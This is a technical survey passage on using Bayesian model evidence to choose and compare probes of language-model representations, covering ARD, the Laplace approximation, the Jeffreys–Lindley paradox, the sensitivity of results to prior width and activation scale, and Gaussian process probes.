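Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each weight its own prior precision and tunes these precisions using the model evidence. If a weight's precision becomes very high, its prior narrows to a spike at zero and the weight drops out of the probe. *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection Using variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (2024) traces the idea to work by MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s. Later work showed that the prior variance can reach exactly zero.

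For a linear probe whose coordinates are uncorrelated in the data, the rule is simple. Let ŵ be the ordinary least-squares estimate of a weight and e its standard error. The prior variance with the highest evidence is then

v² = ŵ² − e² if |ŵ| > e, and 0 otherwise

So ARD keeps a weight only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. In the four-word example, the first weight has ŵ = 1 and e² = ¼, which gives the prior variance of 0.75. If every word is at zero on the second coordinate, the evidence is the same for any prior variance on the second weight, so ARD leaves that variance unchanged. After the researcher adds the 1,000 words at (0, 1), half of them nouns, the second weight has ŵ = 0 and ARD removes it.

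Immer and colleagues applied ARD to linear probes for English part of speech. For all four representations they tried, the learned precisions formed two clusters, and the precisions in one cluster were high enough to effectively set the corresponding weights to zero. The precisions were highest for random vectors, where the probe can learn only which tag is most common. The clusters suggest that good linear probes ignore parts of a representation, so Immer and colleagues propose using ARD to find which neurons carry a property. This analysis was separate from their main results, which use one precision per weight matrix or bias vector.

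### Results on 28 tasks

Twenty-four of the tasks concern words or pairs of words in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. They cover part of speech, tense, number, case and dependency-arc labels, though not every property in every language. The other four are English sentence tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. CommitmentBank involves judging whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause, and RTE and MultiNLI involve judging whether one text follows from another.

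For the word and arc tasks, Immer and colleagues compared multilingual BERT and fastText with two baselines. One baseline draws a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so it carries no information. The other gives each word a fixed random vector, which encodes only the word's identity. For the sentence tasks, they compared random vectors, fastText, BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and T5, representing each text by the average of its token vectors. The candidate probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 tanh units.

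Random vectors never had higher evidence than a trained representation. They did worst on tasks with many classes, such as part of speech and arc labels. Their best probe was always linear, and Immer and colleagues suspect that it just predicted the most common class. Random vectors did better when each word kept the same vector, which lets a probe learn the word's usual tag, than when a new vector was drawn at each occurrence.

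Immer and colleagues present this as solving the problem of random representations that score as well as trained ones. But the most troublesome cases in earlier work were untrained networks such as Hewitt and Liang's Proj0, which are much harder to beat than a vector of pure noise because they keep the identity of the word and some information about its neighbours. Voita and Titov's comparison of trained and untrained ELMo is a stricter test of the same general idea, and the trained network usually had the shorter code.

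The ranking of fastText and multilingual BERT depended on the property and the language. The evidence was higher for fastText on tense, and higher for BERT on case in every language except Turkish, where fastText led on all the word-level tasks. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to the way the language builds words from chains of suffixes, as in "evlerimizde" ("in our houses"). FastText suits such a language because it composes a word's vector from the vectors of its parts. BERT led in all the languages on dependency arcs, which depend on how two words in a sentence relate.

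The Turkish result matches the earlier measurements by Pimentel and colleagues, whose probes also extracted more part-of-speech information from fastText than from BERT.

T5 had the highest evidence on all four sentence tasks, but the differences between representations were small on BoolQ, CommitmentBank and RTE. On BoolQ and RTE, the trained representations were barely above random vectors, and a linear probe was best for every representation. The probes had probably learned to do little more than predict the most common answer. T5 and the others may still encode the relevant information. Averaging the token vectors discards most of what relates a question to its passage, and Immer and colleagues name this as a likely cause of the weak results.

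### The argument over linear probes

Researchers who preferred linear probes worried that flexible ones would memorise the labels, while those who preferred neural probes worried that linear ones would miss information. If each representation has its own best probe, the two groups no longer have to agree on one design for every representation. They can use the model evidence to judge whether each representation warrants a more flexible probe.

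In the earlier example, the representation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label records whether they differ. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, so it needs about one bit to encode each label. If a neural probe's prior gives a probability of only 1/1,000 to weights that implement the right rule with near certainty, its evidence is at least about 1/1,000 however many labels there are, so it needs at most about 10 bits to encode them all. After about ten labels, the neural probe has the higher evidence because it encodes the labels in fewer bits, even though it is the more complex probe.

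On the word and arc tasks, the best probe usually had at least one hidden layer for every representation except random vectors. Linear probes can overfit too, despite their reputation for being safe. On German part-of-speech data with BERT vectors, weaker weight decay widened the gap between a linear probe's loss on training words and its loss on new words, and lowered the probe's model evidence. A linear probe with 768 inputs and 16 tags has over 12,000 weights, which is enough to overfit.

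If anything, the Laplace approximation underestimates the evidence for neural probes. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) illustrate why with a simple example in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Their model predicts observations from sin(w), so shifting w by 2π leaves the predictions unchanged. As they widen a flat prior on w, it covers more of these equivalent values, and the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it counts only one of the posterior's peaks.

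Neural probes have many such peaks. In a probe with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units, reordering the units leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit. This gives 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent settings of the weights. If their peaks don't overlap, counting only one of them lowers the log evidence by about 625 bits. A logistic linear probe with a Gaussian prior has a single peak, so its evidence isn't underestimated in this way. Neural probes had the highest evidence on most word-level tasks despite this underestimate, although other errors in the approximation could raise or lower the estimates. The curvature at the peak may describe the rest of the posterior poorly, and the factorised form of H adds further error.

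The result about linear probes has two limits. First, it depends on the number of labels. A flexible probe's initial disadvantage matters less as labels accumulate, so a smaller treebank might favour linear probes more often. Second, some researchers use linear probes to find out whether a single linear map can recover the property, perhaps because a later layer might apply one. They need the evidence for linear probes alone, even if a neural probe has higher evidence.

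Current studies usually choose a probe's regularisation without calculating the model evidence. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of misconceptions in a model's activations, trains both linear and neural probes with the same regularisation at every layer. This amounts to assuming one prior throughout. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chooses each probe's penalty from eight values by cross-validation, using only data that it doesn't use to score the probe. This removes much of the unfairness that Immer and colleagues objected to, without any Bayesian calculation. But unlike the evidence, cross-validation doesn't reward a representation for making the task easy to learn from the first few labels.

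### How much is encoded?

Evidence ranks pairs of representations and probes, but it doesn't measure information. It depends on the number of labelled examples and on how common each label is, so a log evidence of −500 bits means little without a baseline. A researcher could subtract the log evidence of the best probe that ignores the representation. In the eight-word example, where this baseline probe gives every word the same noun probability, the useful coordinate's log evidence is higher by log₂(630/25) = 4.66 bits, or 0.58 bits per label. The coordinate's true mutual information with the label is 1 bit, because it determines the label completely. The gain per label is smaller because the probe had to learn the relation from the same eight labels.

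Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, object that a single number can't show where an inductive bias comes from. A representation might have high evidence because it puts the property on one coordinate, because it groups similar words, or because its scale happens to suit the prior. They instead estimate which penalty would explain the weights a network has learned. At the minimum of a penalised loss, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the training loss. The training gradient is known, so they can solve for the strength of the penalty.

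In the four-word probe, for example, a weight of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.2 on each word, and the four errors pull the weight upwards with a total force of 0.8. A weight-decay penalty λ pulls it back with a force of 0.8λ, so λ must be 1, which is the penalty that produced the probe. Rudoler and colleagues recovered known penalties in this way and also estimated the effects of early stopping and dropout. For probes, the method could reveal priors that researchers impose without stating. It doesn't rank representations, so it would complement model evidence rather than replace it.

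Dakhmouche and colleagues also compared models by probability when they used Bayesian regressions to predict a language model's errors. The log ratio of the probabilities from the correct-answer and wrong-answer models was more useful than either probability alone. That ratio is computed for one new question after training, whereas the evidence is the probability a model gives to all the labels before training, which is why the evidence can measure how easy a representation is to learn from.

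### Evidence and generalisation

A probe with high evidence may still predict new words poorly. As the section on variational probes explained, the log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities a probe gives to each label as it arrives, starting with the first. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved a related result in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. Suppose we leave out p of the N examples, train on the rest, and average the log probability of a left-out example over every possible choice of p examples. Adding up these averages for p = 1, 2, …, N gives exactly the log evidence.

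We can check this using the coin with a flat prior and the results A, A, B. The average log loss per held-out result is 1.33 bits when one result is left out, 1.25 bits when two are left out, and 1 bit when all three are left out. These add up to 3.58 bits, which is the negative log of the evidence (1/12). Ordinary cross-validation would report only one of these three averages.

Immer and colleagues cite this equality in support of the evidence, which they describe as extensive cross-validation. Fong and Holmes use it to warn that a tenth of the terms in the evidence come from predictions based, on average, on less than 5% of the data. Such predictions depend heavily on the prior. In one of their examples, a sufficiently wide prior made the evidence favour a flat line even though the data came from a sloping one. They recommend training on some of the data, perhaps 10% or half, before scoring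 begins.

Lotfi and colleagues show how much early predictions can affect the evidence. They generated 100 data points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, the higher ones weaker, and compared a model with all nine frequencies against one with only the first three. The larger model predicts new points better after about 50 points. But its log evidence on all 100 points was 28.9 nats, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model, and the smaller model's evidence would have stayed higher up to 296 points. When they scored only the last 15 or so points given the others, which they call the conditional marginal likelihood, the larger model scored 28.9 nats and the smaller one 11.45. Giving the larger model a prior that favors weaker high frequencies also solved the problem, and the model then predicted well both early and late.

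They then tested 25 image classifiers, using the same Laplace method that Immer and colleagues use for probes. With a fixed narrow prior, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. With wider priors, this correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy hardly changed. Tuning a separate precision for each layer, as Immer and colleagues do, made the correlation positive again. Tuning a single precision for the whole network left it negative among plain convolutional networks. Immer and colleagues therefore avoid the worst setting in their probing work, but there is no general rule for how many precisions are enough.

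Kirsch's ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* disputes part of the remedy. Kirsch found that code for the image-classifier experiments computed an ordinary validation loss instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and replied that it affected one panel of one figure and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. Kirsch still argues that a validation loss computed with averaged predictions tracked accuracy even better than the corrected score did. In Kirsch's own test, which used linear regression on 64 features, the evidence didn't identify the best of three models. The conditional version, with half the data used for preparation, identified it only after four-fifths of the data had arrived.

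Both sides agree that evidence and generalisation differ, but the difference matters less for probing than for building image classifiers. A researcher who wants the best tagger a given treebank can produce should use the loss on new words, as Bayesian mutual information does. Immer and colleagues want to know how much a representation helps a probe that starts with no labels, so the score should include the early predictions. The criticism applies more to how they choose the probe, because a few bad early predictions can rule out one that would have been best by the end of the treebank.

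The Laplace approximation may also be inaccurate. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) criticizes the approximation for covering only one peak of the posterior and for being sensitive to the prior variance, but still considers the evidence a reasonable way to select models. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) is more critical, noting that the approximation can cause severe underfitting and that its result can change when the same network is written with different parameters. Logistic linear probes are among the easier cases, since their posterior has one peak and approaches a Gaussian as the number of labels grows.

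### Tuning the prior on the same labels

Immer and colleagues choose the prior by how well it predicts the labels, then score the representation on those same labels, so strictly speaking the prior is no longer assumed before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong by using a neural network to set the mean of a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, and training the network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on one probe that has memorised the labels has very high evidence but doesn't help predict the labels of new words.

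The damage from tuning depends on the number of settings. Choosing among three architectures is nearly harmless. An agent that gave each a probability of 1/3 would have at least a third of the best one's evidence, so picking the best afterwards adds at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to the log evidence.

Tuning the precisions can raise the evidence for a linear probe even when none of its 768 uncorrelated coordinates is related to the label. If all the coordinates have the same scale and share one precision, tuning it raises the log evidence by only about 0.36 bits on average, compared with a probe that ignores the representation. With ARD, each coordinate has its own precision, and by the one-standard-error rule 32% of the weights, or about 244, survive by chance. Each coordinate adds 0.17 bits on average, so the total gain is about 133 bits. This gain would be negligible on a treebank with 100,000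 labels, but with 1,000 labels it comes to 0.13 bits per label, which could be enough to reverse the ranking of two similar representations.

Immer and colleagues' main ranking uses only a handful of precisions, so it is fairly safe from this kind of overfitting. They also split their word-level data so that no word appeared in both the training and test sets. On the German data, they plotted the evidence next to the loss on new words to check the choice of weight decay. The ARD results need more caution because a weight that survives isn't necessarily relevant, particularly when there are few labels.

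The more thorough solution is to treat the precisions as uncertain too. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) points out that maximising the evidence gives only a point estimate of the prior's settings. It proposes using the Laplace approximation to average over a model's many parameters, and sampling to average over the few remaining settings. For a probe, this would mean averaging over the weights and the strengths of weight decay. A precision that happened to suit the labels would then be weighted by how plausible it was beforehand.

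## How the choice of prior can reverse a conclusion

A researcher who averages over strengths of weight decay must still choose a prior for those strengths. That choice can decide whether a set of labels counts for or against the claim that a representation encodes a property, even when the probe has only one weight.

### One weight and three priors

Suppose a representation has one coordinate r, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher has N = 100 labelled words. The probe models each word's label as t = wr + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. The least-squares estimate ŵ has a standard error of 1/√N = 0.1. The estimate is 0.25, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero (z = 2.5). An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.012, so many researchers would report that the coordinate encodes the property.

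A Bayesian comparison needs two hypotheses, "not encoded", where w is exactly 0, and "encoded", where w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation v. The Bayes factor is the evidence for "encoded" divided by the evidence for "not encoded", so a factor of 3 means that the labels are three times as probable under "encoded" as under "not encoded".

1. Given w, the estimate ŵ is Gaussian with mean w and variance 1/N. It contains everything the labels reveal about w.
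2. Under "not encoded", ŵ therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/N.
3. Under "encoded", the spread of the prior adds to the spread of the noise, so ŵ has mean 0 and variance v² + 1/N.
4. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two densities at the observed ŵ. The wider density has a lower peak, by a factor of √(1 + Nv²), but it falls off more slowly. Taking natural logarithms gives

ln BF = −½ ln(1 + Nv²) + ½z² · Nv²/(1 + Nv²)

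The first term is a penalty for the width of the prior and has no limit. The second term is the gain from fitting the estimate better and cannot exceed ½z², which is 3.125 here.

| Prior width v | ln BF | Bayes factor | Posterior mean of w | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 3.4 | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| 10 | −1.48 | 0.23 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

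With the widest prior, the Bayes factor is about 4.4 to 1 against encoding. If the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of "encoded" is 77%, 69% or 19%, depending only on v.

The conclusion reverses at a prior width of about 2.3. The width most favourable to encoding, 0.23, gives a Bayes factor of only 5.5, which is modest support for a result with a p-value of 0.012. Stronger results are much harder to reverse. If the estimate were 5 standard errors from zero, the prior would need a width of about 27,000 for the labels to count as evidence against encoding.

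### Why a weak prior is not neutral

Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Harold Jeffreys mentioned it in 1939, and Lindley made it famous in 1957. Lindley kept z fixed and let the number of observations grow. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives an example that applies to a probe with v = 1. With 16,818 labels and an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, a significance test barely rejects "not encoded" at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who started with even odds is 95% sure that "not encoded" is true.

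Robert doesn't find this version very troubling, because z would not stay fixed in practice. If the true weight isn't zero, z grows with the square root of N and both methods eventually agree. The version that matters for probing keeps the data fixed and widens the prior. As v goes to infinity, the Bayes factor goes to zero whatever the labels are. Switching off weight decay amounts to using an infinitely wide prior, so no labels could then support "encoded".

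A wide prior on w implies a strong assumption about the data, even when it is meant to express ignorance about w. In this probe, a weight w explains a share w²/(w² + 1) of the variance of the labels. The median share under the prior is 98% for v = 10, 31% for v = 1, and 0.5% for v = 0.1. The estimate of 0.25 corresponds to about 6%. So the researcher who chose v = 10 was testing whether the coordinate determines the label almost completely, and the labels are evidence against that.

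Robert argues more generally that someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts has no grounds for choosing it over a precise null hypothesis. Lotfi and colleagues likewise argue that sensitivity to the prior is not a defect of the evidence, since the evidence is the probability that the prior would generate the data. Both arguments are sound, but they require probing papers to report v with any Bayes factor, because "encoded" is a different hypothesis for each value of v.

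### Predictions forget the prior, but evidence does not

Between v = 1 and v = 10, the posterior mean and standard deviation in the table hardly change. A researcher who uses the two posteriors to predict new labels would get almost identical results. Yet the Bayes factors differ almost tenfold. When Nv² is large, the formula simplifies to

ln BF ≈ ½z² − ½ ln N − ln v

and the last term doesn't depend on N. The posterior mean, by contrast, is ŵ multiplied by Nv²/(1 + Nv²), which approaches 1 as labels accumulate.

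Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) describe the same contrast in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. For a parameter of about unit size, widening the prior from 100 to 1,000 divides the evidence by about ten but does not appreciably change the posterior. They conclude that anyone who uses the evidence must be willing to defend every detail of the prior, even those that seem irrelevant. *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (2018) adds that checking whether a prior gives sensible posteriors is far from enough to make the evidence meaningful.

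More labels do settle whether the property is encoded. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 labels and ŵ stays at 0.25, so that z rises to 7.9. The log Bayes factors are then 27.2, 27.8 and 25.5 for the three priors. The last two Bayes factors still differ almost tenfold, but all three support encoding by more than a hundred billion to one.

Comparisons between representations are more sensitive to the prior because its effect adds up over weights. Making the prior ten times wider lowers the log evidence by log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for each weight that the labels determine well. For a probe with one output, that comes to 996 bits on a representation with 300 coordinates and 2,551 bits on one with 768. The wider prior moves the comparison by 1,555 bits in favour of the smaller representation, although the predictions may be practically the same. With 100,000 labels, this is only 0.016 bits per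 label, but it could still decide a close ranking.

A wide prior such as Pimentel and Cotterell's affects Bayesian mutual information mostly when there are few training examples, but it affects model evidence and variational codelengths at every training set size.

### The same prior on different representations

The effect of a prior depends on the scale of the representation, as the earlier example with shrunken vectors showed. Multiplying the activations by 10 has the same effect as widening the prior tenfold, because a weight w on 10r makes the same predictions as a weight of 10w on r. With v = 1, this rescaling changes the Bayes factor in the one-weight example from 2.2 to 0.23.

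Differences of this size are common inside one network. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the vector tends to get longer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found rapid growth across the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the vectors often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Applying the same penalty to the raw activations of every layer therefore gives the later layers a much wider prior in effect. If a study then ranks the layers by evidence, part of the ranking may reflect the length of the vectors.

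The effect of the prior's width also depends on the number of coordinates. With 768 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the weights' contributions to the variance of the prediction add up to about 768v². At v = 0.1 this is 7.7, so nearly every probe drawn from the prior explains close to 88% of the variance of the labels. With one coordinate, the same width gave a median of 0.5%. Gelman and colleagues warn that in high dimensions generally, independent priors that look harmless individually can together put almost all their probability on a thin shell of weight vectors with nearly the same length. Dividing v² by the number of coordinates keeps the expected total the same however many there are.

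### What standardising changes

Many researchers deal with scale by standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work trained linear probes on raw activations. It standardises them instead because the variance of individual coordinates differed substantially between layers, and points out that standardising doesn't affect whether a linear probe with a bias term can separate two classes.

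Standardising does affect the prior, however. A prior of width v on a standardised weight is a prior of width v/σ on the raw one, where σ is the coordinate's standard deviation. Coordinates that barely vary are thus allowed very large raw weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that shows why this matters. For uncorrelated coordinates, a linear probe with weight-decay penalty λ gives each one the weight

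w = c / (σ² + λ/N)

where c is the coordinate's covariance with the label in the sample. Take 100 words and two coordinates. One has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.25 with the label. The other has variance 0.0001 and is unrelated to the label, but chance gives it a covariance of 0.001, which is a typical size for such a coordinate.

| Probe | Weight on the informative coordinate | Weight on the unrelated coordinate |
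|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 10 |
| λ = 1, raw activations | 0.248 | 0.099 |
| λ = 1, standardised activations, weights converted back | 0.248 | 9.9 |

Without a penalty, the probe's direction lies almost entirely along a coordinate unrelated to the label. The penalty corrects this on raw activations, but standardising them undoes the correction. In real activations, coordinates are correlated, so the reversal will usually be less complete. Dividing all the coordinates by the same number would remove the difference in overall scale without this side effect.

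Emneby and colleagues tested how the penalty changes the directions that probes find. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. Without a penalty, which is equivalent to a flat prior, the probe fitted its training data best, with an error of 0.07, but swapping the component did no better than leaving the model alone (a loss of 13.7 either way). With λ = 10,000, a prior about a hundredth as wide as the noise, the probe's error rose to 0.25 and the loss from swapping fell to 7.1. A researcher using a flat prior could have concluded that the model doesn't use a linear direction for birth year. The ideal penalty depends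 on the purpose, though, and the swaps worked less well again when the penalty became too strong.

A prior that is too narrow can also lower a probe's accuracy, making a property look poorly encoded. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on standardised activations with 64,000 examples in 11 classes. Its software sets regularisation through a constant C, which equals the prior variance of each weight. With C = 1/64,000, a prior width of 0.004, one layer's accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.418. Having many labels doesn't prevent this if the researcher narrows the prior as the number of labels grows.

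### Learning the width, or describing functions instead

One can also choose the width that maximizes the evidence, as Immer and colleagues' method does. For the one-weight probe, this gives v = 0.23 and the maximum Bayes factor of 5.5. The result then doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because multiplying them by 10 makes the best v ten times smaller. But this choice biases the test towards "encoded". A width of zero makes the two hypotheses identical, with a Bayes factor of 1, so the best width can never give a factor below 1, and the labels can never support the conclusion that a property is missing.

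Learning the width can also make the prior too narrow. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case where the weights that predict best are large but some smaller weights fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the best weights also includes many that fit badly, so the evidence may be higher for a narrower prior that makes the best weights improbable. This bias disappears with more data.

Averaging over prior widths avoids both choosing a single width and using the one-sided test. If the researcher gives widths of 0.1, 1 and 10 equal probability in advance, the overall Bayes factor is the average of the three widths' Bayes factors, about 1.9. This result depends on which widths are included, but adding an extremely wide prior to these three can reduce it by at most a quarter, whereas using that prior alone could reduce it to nearly zero.

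Immer and colleagues also allow function priors, which apply directly to the probe's outputs. If a linear probe has a weight prior of width v, its output for a word with vector r has variance v² rᵀr, which grows with the length of the vector. A researcher can instead give every output the same variance, a², and set the covariance between two words' outputs to a² times the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Then multiplying every vector by 10 or repeating every coordinate ten times changes nothing.

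This function prior is equivalent to an ordinary weight prior on vectors rescaled to length 1, so any information in their original lengths is lost. Other function priors measure similarity by distance, and they depend on the scale of the vectors unless the researcher adjusts the unit of distance. The researcher still has to choose a, and setting a too high has the same Jeffreys–Lindley effect as setting v too high. But a has the advantage of describing predictions. Before seeing any labels, a researcher can more easily judge whether to expect a probe to be 99% confident than whether a weight of 3 is plausible.

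### A prior built from the ambiguity of each concept

The priors so far treat all the inputs alike. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, give each input its own prior width, based on how reliably they can measure it. Their method, U-ACE, explains an image classifier using concepts that people understand, such as "sea" or "tree". It scores every image for every concept and fits a linear regression from these scores to the classifier's output for a class, such as "coast". Each concept's weight measures its importance. This goes further than an ordinary probe, which only predicts the concept from the activations.

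The prior comes from the noise in the concept scores:

1. CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, gives the cosine similarity cos θ between an image and the name of the concept.
2. U-ACE looks for a direction in the classifier's last layer that reproduces CLIP's scores over the whole set of images. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is cos α. If the classifier doesn't encode the concept, or the concept is hard to make out in the images, the match is poor and α is large.
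3. The concept's score for an image should then lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α). The middle of this range is cos θ cos α, and the error on either side is sin θ sin α.
4. Averaging the error over all the images gives a noise level e for the concept. Its weight receives a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation √λ/e, where λ is a constant that U-ACE fits to the data.

Suppose two concepts both have θ = 75° for a typical image, but α is 20° for one and 60° for the other. The errors are 0.33 and 0.84, so the second, more ambiguous concept gets a prior 2.5 times narrower. Its scores are also about half as large, which narrows the prior further. The ambiguous concept's expected contribution is therefore about 4.8 times smaller before the regression is fitted to any outputs.

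Piratla and colleagues tested the prior on a network that classifies images into 50 scene types, using 730 concepts. Their reference was a regression on hand-assigned concept labels. They ranked the concepts by importance, divided each rank by the number of concepts, and averaged the difference from the reference ranking over the reference's 20 most important concepts. A random ranking would score about 0.49. The two columns are for different sets of images, and lower scores are better.

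| Method | ADE20K | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression with an ordinary prior | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The same, with U-ACE's noise added to the scores | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Replacing U-ACE's prior with the ordinary one, which has the same width for every concept, made the explanations little better than random. For "coast", the ordinary regression's top ten concepts included "lake" and "island" but also "hen", "mosque" and "windshield", while U-ACE's included "sea", "lake", "island" and "lighthouse". Simply adding the noise to the data made the explanations worse, so the benefit came from how U-ACE used the noise.

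The ablation doesn't show that only a prior based on ambiguity would work. U-ACE also sets small weights to zero, which may account for part of the gap, since Piratla and colleagues suggest that such sparsity helped one of the competing methods. With better-chosen penalties, two non-Bayesian methods came close, with distances from the reference of 0.12 and 0.11 for one based on logistic regression and 0.14 and 0.13 for one based on the lasso, which also sets weights to zero. But their importance scores changed more when the researchers switched image sets, by 0.46 and 0.34 on average, compared with 0.19 for U-ACE. Weakening the logistic regression's penalty reduced its change to 0.12 but raised its distance from the reference to 0.29 and 0.35. On a dataset of birds with 112 carefully cleaned attributes, U-ACE's advantage over both methods was very small.

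### What a probing paper should report

A reader can check a prior only if the paper gives its width relative to the scale of the activations. The paper should therefore report the typical length of the activation vectors at each layer, how the activations were standardised, if at all, and the exact form of the penalty, since C, λ and λ/N are all in use. If the researchers standardised the activations and then interpret the probe's direction, they should also confirm that they converted the weights back to the raw scale.

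Gelman and colleagues suggest judging a prior by asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" For a probe, the researcher can draw a few hundred sets of weights from the prior, apply them to the real representations and look at the predictions before using any labels. A paper could report the share of variance these probes explain or, for a classifier, how often they give one class a probability above 99%. If they nearly always do, the prior is not weak in any useful sense.

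The conclusion should also come with a sweep over prior widths. *Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* (2018), a review of how evolutionary biologists use model evidence to choose between models, recommends a sensitivity check with every Bayesian model comparison. It also notes that cross-validation depends less on the prior, so the same plot should show both held-out loss and the evidence. If the evidence changes with prior width but the held-out loss doesn't, the Jeffreys–Lindley effect is the likely reason.

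Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, include such a check in their criteria. They use evidence to decide which geometric shape, such as a circle or a helix, best describes how language models represent numbers during arithmetic. A shape receives their highest grade only if it keeps the highest evidence under three prior variances, each with three random seeds. They also repeat the analysis with every activation rescaled to length 1. Varying the prior is a reasonable precaution because their most complex shape has two more features than the baseline, which means 18 more weights in a nine-dimensional space, the median for their probes. If the data determine all of those weights well, increasing the prior's standard deviation tenfold could lower the shape's log evidence by 41 nats relative to the baseline. Their usual threshold for selecting a shape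 is 5 nats.

A sweep has to cover a wide enough range. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, tried seven values of C from 0.0001 to 100, corresponding to prior widths from 0.01 to 10. It reports that for 45 of the 120 selected probes, the chosen C was at one end of this range, so a better value might lie outside it.

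For the one-weight probe, the labels favour encoding at every prior width up to 2.3, by at most 5.5 to 1. At a width of 2.3, half of the probes drawn from the prior would explain more than 70% of the variance of the labels, so the result is mild support for encoding for anyone who expects a weaker relation.

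## Gaussian process probes: telling fuzzy concepts from missing labels

A distribution over probes can also help interpret the prediction for a single input. Suppose a probe gives an olive a 50% probability of being a fruit. The reason may be that people disagree about olives or that the researcher labelled nothing similar, and the prediction alone doesn't show which. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases by fitting a distribution over classifiers.

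Wang and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which about 60% of people called an olive a fruit. This disagreement is aleatory uncertainty, which more labels would help measure more accurately but would not reduce. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who sees an olive in a martini glass, hears it called by the invented word "blicket", and has to judge whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket. A few more examples would settle the question. The distinction is useful because epistemic uncertainty can guide which data to collect next (*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, 2024).

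### Two ways to predict 0.5

For a single input, let g be the probability that its label is positive. The researcher doesn't know g, and Wang and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as pseudo-counts of positive and negative labels. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]. In their experiments the prior is Beta(0.1, 0.1), and each label adds 5 to the corresponding parameter. The last column gives the entropy the next label would have if g were known, averaged over the distribution of g. This average is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

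| Labels at this input | Distribution of g | Mean | Standard deviation | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| One positive, one negative | Beta(5.1, 5.1) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Ten of each | Beta(50.1, 50.1) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A probe that outputs only the mean gives 0.5 in every row. With no labels, 64% of the probability lies on values of g below 0.01 or above 0.99. The concept is therefore probably sharp under the prior, and the mean is 0.5 because we don't know which side of the boundary the input is on. After two conflicting labels, most of the probability lies near 0.5, so the concept looks fuzzy at this input.

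### From one input to a whole classifier

The method uses a Gaussian process so that a label for one input also informs predictions for others. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(r, r′) sets the covariance between the values at two representations, so a label affects predictions for similar inputs more than for dissimilar ones.

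1. At every input, g starts as Beta(ε, ε). One can write such a variable as A/(A + B), where A and B are independent Gamma variables, each with mean and variance ε.
2. The method approximates ln A and ln B by Gaussians. Matching the mean and variance of A requires a variance of v = ln(1 + 1/ε) and a mean of μ = ln ε − v/2. For ε = 0.1, these are 2.40 and −3.50.
3. Two independent Gaussian processes, f_A and f_B, extend these Gaussians to all inputs, with k(r, r) = v everywhere. Each pair of functions drawn from them gives one classifier, g(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(r))), where f = f_A − f_B.
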